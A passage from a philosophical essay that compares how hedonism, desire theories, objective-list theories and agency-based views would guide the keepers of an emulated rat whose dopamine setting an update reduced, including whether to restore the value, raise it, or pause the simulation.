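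The analogy is a sensible starting point for the keepers of the emulated rat. If a living rat suddenly stopped working for food, a careful keeper would feed it and look for signs of illness. But the analogy cannot settle disputes that also arise for living rats, such as whether an apathetic animal that is well fed and free of pain has lost anything important. A later paper, *Sims and Vulnerability*, argues that protecting emulations depends more on designing good institutions than on individual ethics. That seems right for routine checks, since an engineer whose project depends on running the rat has a reason not to look hard for suffering.

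What the keepers should do about the dopamine setting, which the update cut from 1 to 0.4, depends partly on their theory of welfare:

| View | What the keepers should do | Attitude to restoring the value to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | Relieve any suffering and give the rat sugar without work | Useful if it leads to more pleasure or less suffering |
| Desire theory that adds up satisfactions | Provide what the rat still wants | Good if they can satisfy most of the restored desires |
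| Desire theory that counts only frustrations | Provide what the rat still wants | Neutral if they can satisfy the restored desires, bad if they cannot |
| Objective-list theories | Provide company and things to explore as well as food | Good if the rat then takes part in them |
| Agency-based views | Give the rat chances to pursue things for itself | Good in itself |

Everyone on this list can accept checking for suffering first. The keepers should look for signs of hunger and nausea as well as pain, and relieve any suffering they find before continuing an experiment. An agency theorist might think other things matter too, but has no reason to ignore suffering.

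Offering sugar that takes no work is also widely acceptable. For a hedonist, it may make up for most of the loss. For a desire theorist, it satisfies whatever desire for sugar remains. Objective-list and agency theorists would accept it while the engineers work on a repair, but not as a permanent solution.

Restoring the value to 1 is more controversial, but most of the disagreement disappears if the keepers also make sure the rat can get what it will then want. The desire theorist who worries only about frustration has no objection to new desires that the rat always satisfies. If the keepers plan to restore the rat's wanting but leave it with a broken lever, both that theorist and the hedonist have good reason to object.

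The keepers could also raise the value above 1 and supply unlimited sugar. The rat would then want sugar more than a healthy rat does and always get it. Only a desire theorist who simply adds up satisfactions would have to call this an improvement. The case closely resembles Parfit's example of addiction, and the experiments with extra dopamine suggest that the rat would not like the sugar any more than before. The other theorists have no reason to recommend the change unless it brings the rat something else of value.

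The views would be much harder to reconcile if the update had damaged liking instead and the engineers could not repair it. The rat would keep working for sugar that gave it no pleasure. If the work was tiring or frustrating, a hedonist might recommend turning down the rat's wanting too. An agency theorist would think this took away the most valuable thing the rat still had. The keepers could give it sugar for very little work, to reduce the effort without removing the motivation. They could also save the rat's state and pause the simulation until someone finds a repair. A hedonist would see little loss in this if the rat had no other pleasures, but an agency theorist would count the pause as a loss because the rat could have been pursuing its goals.
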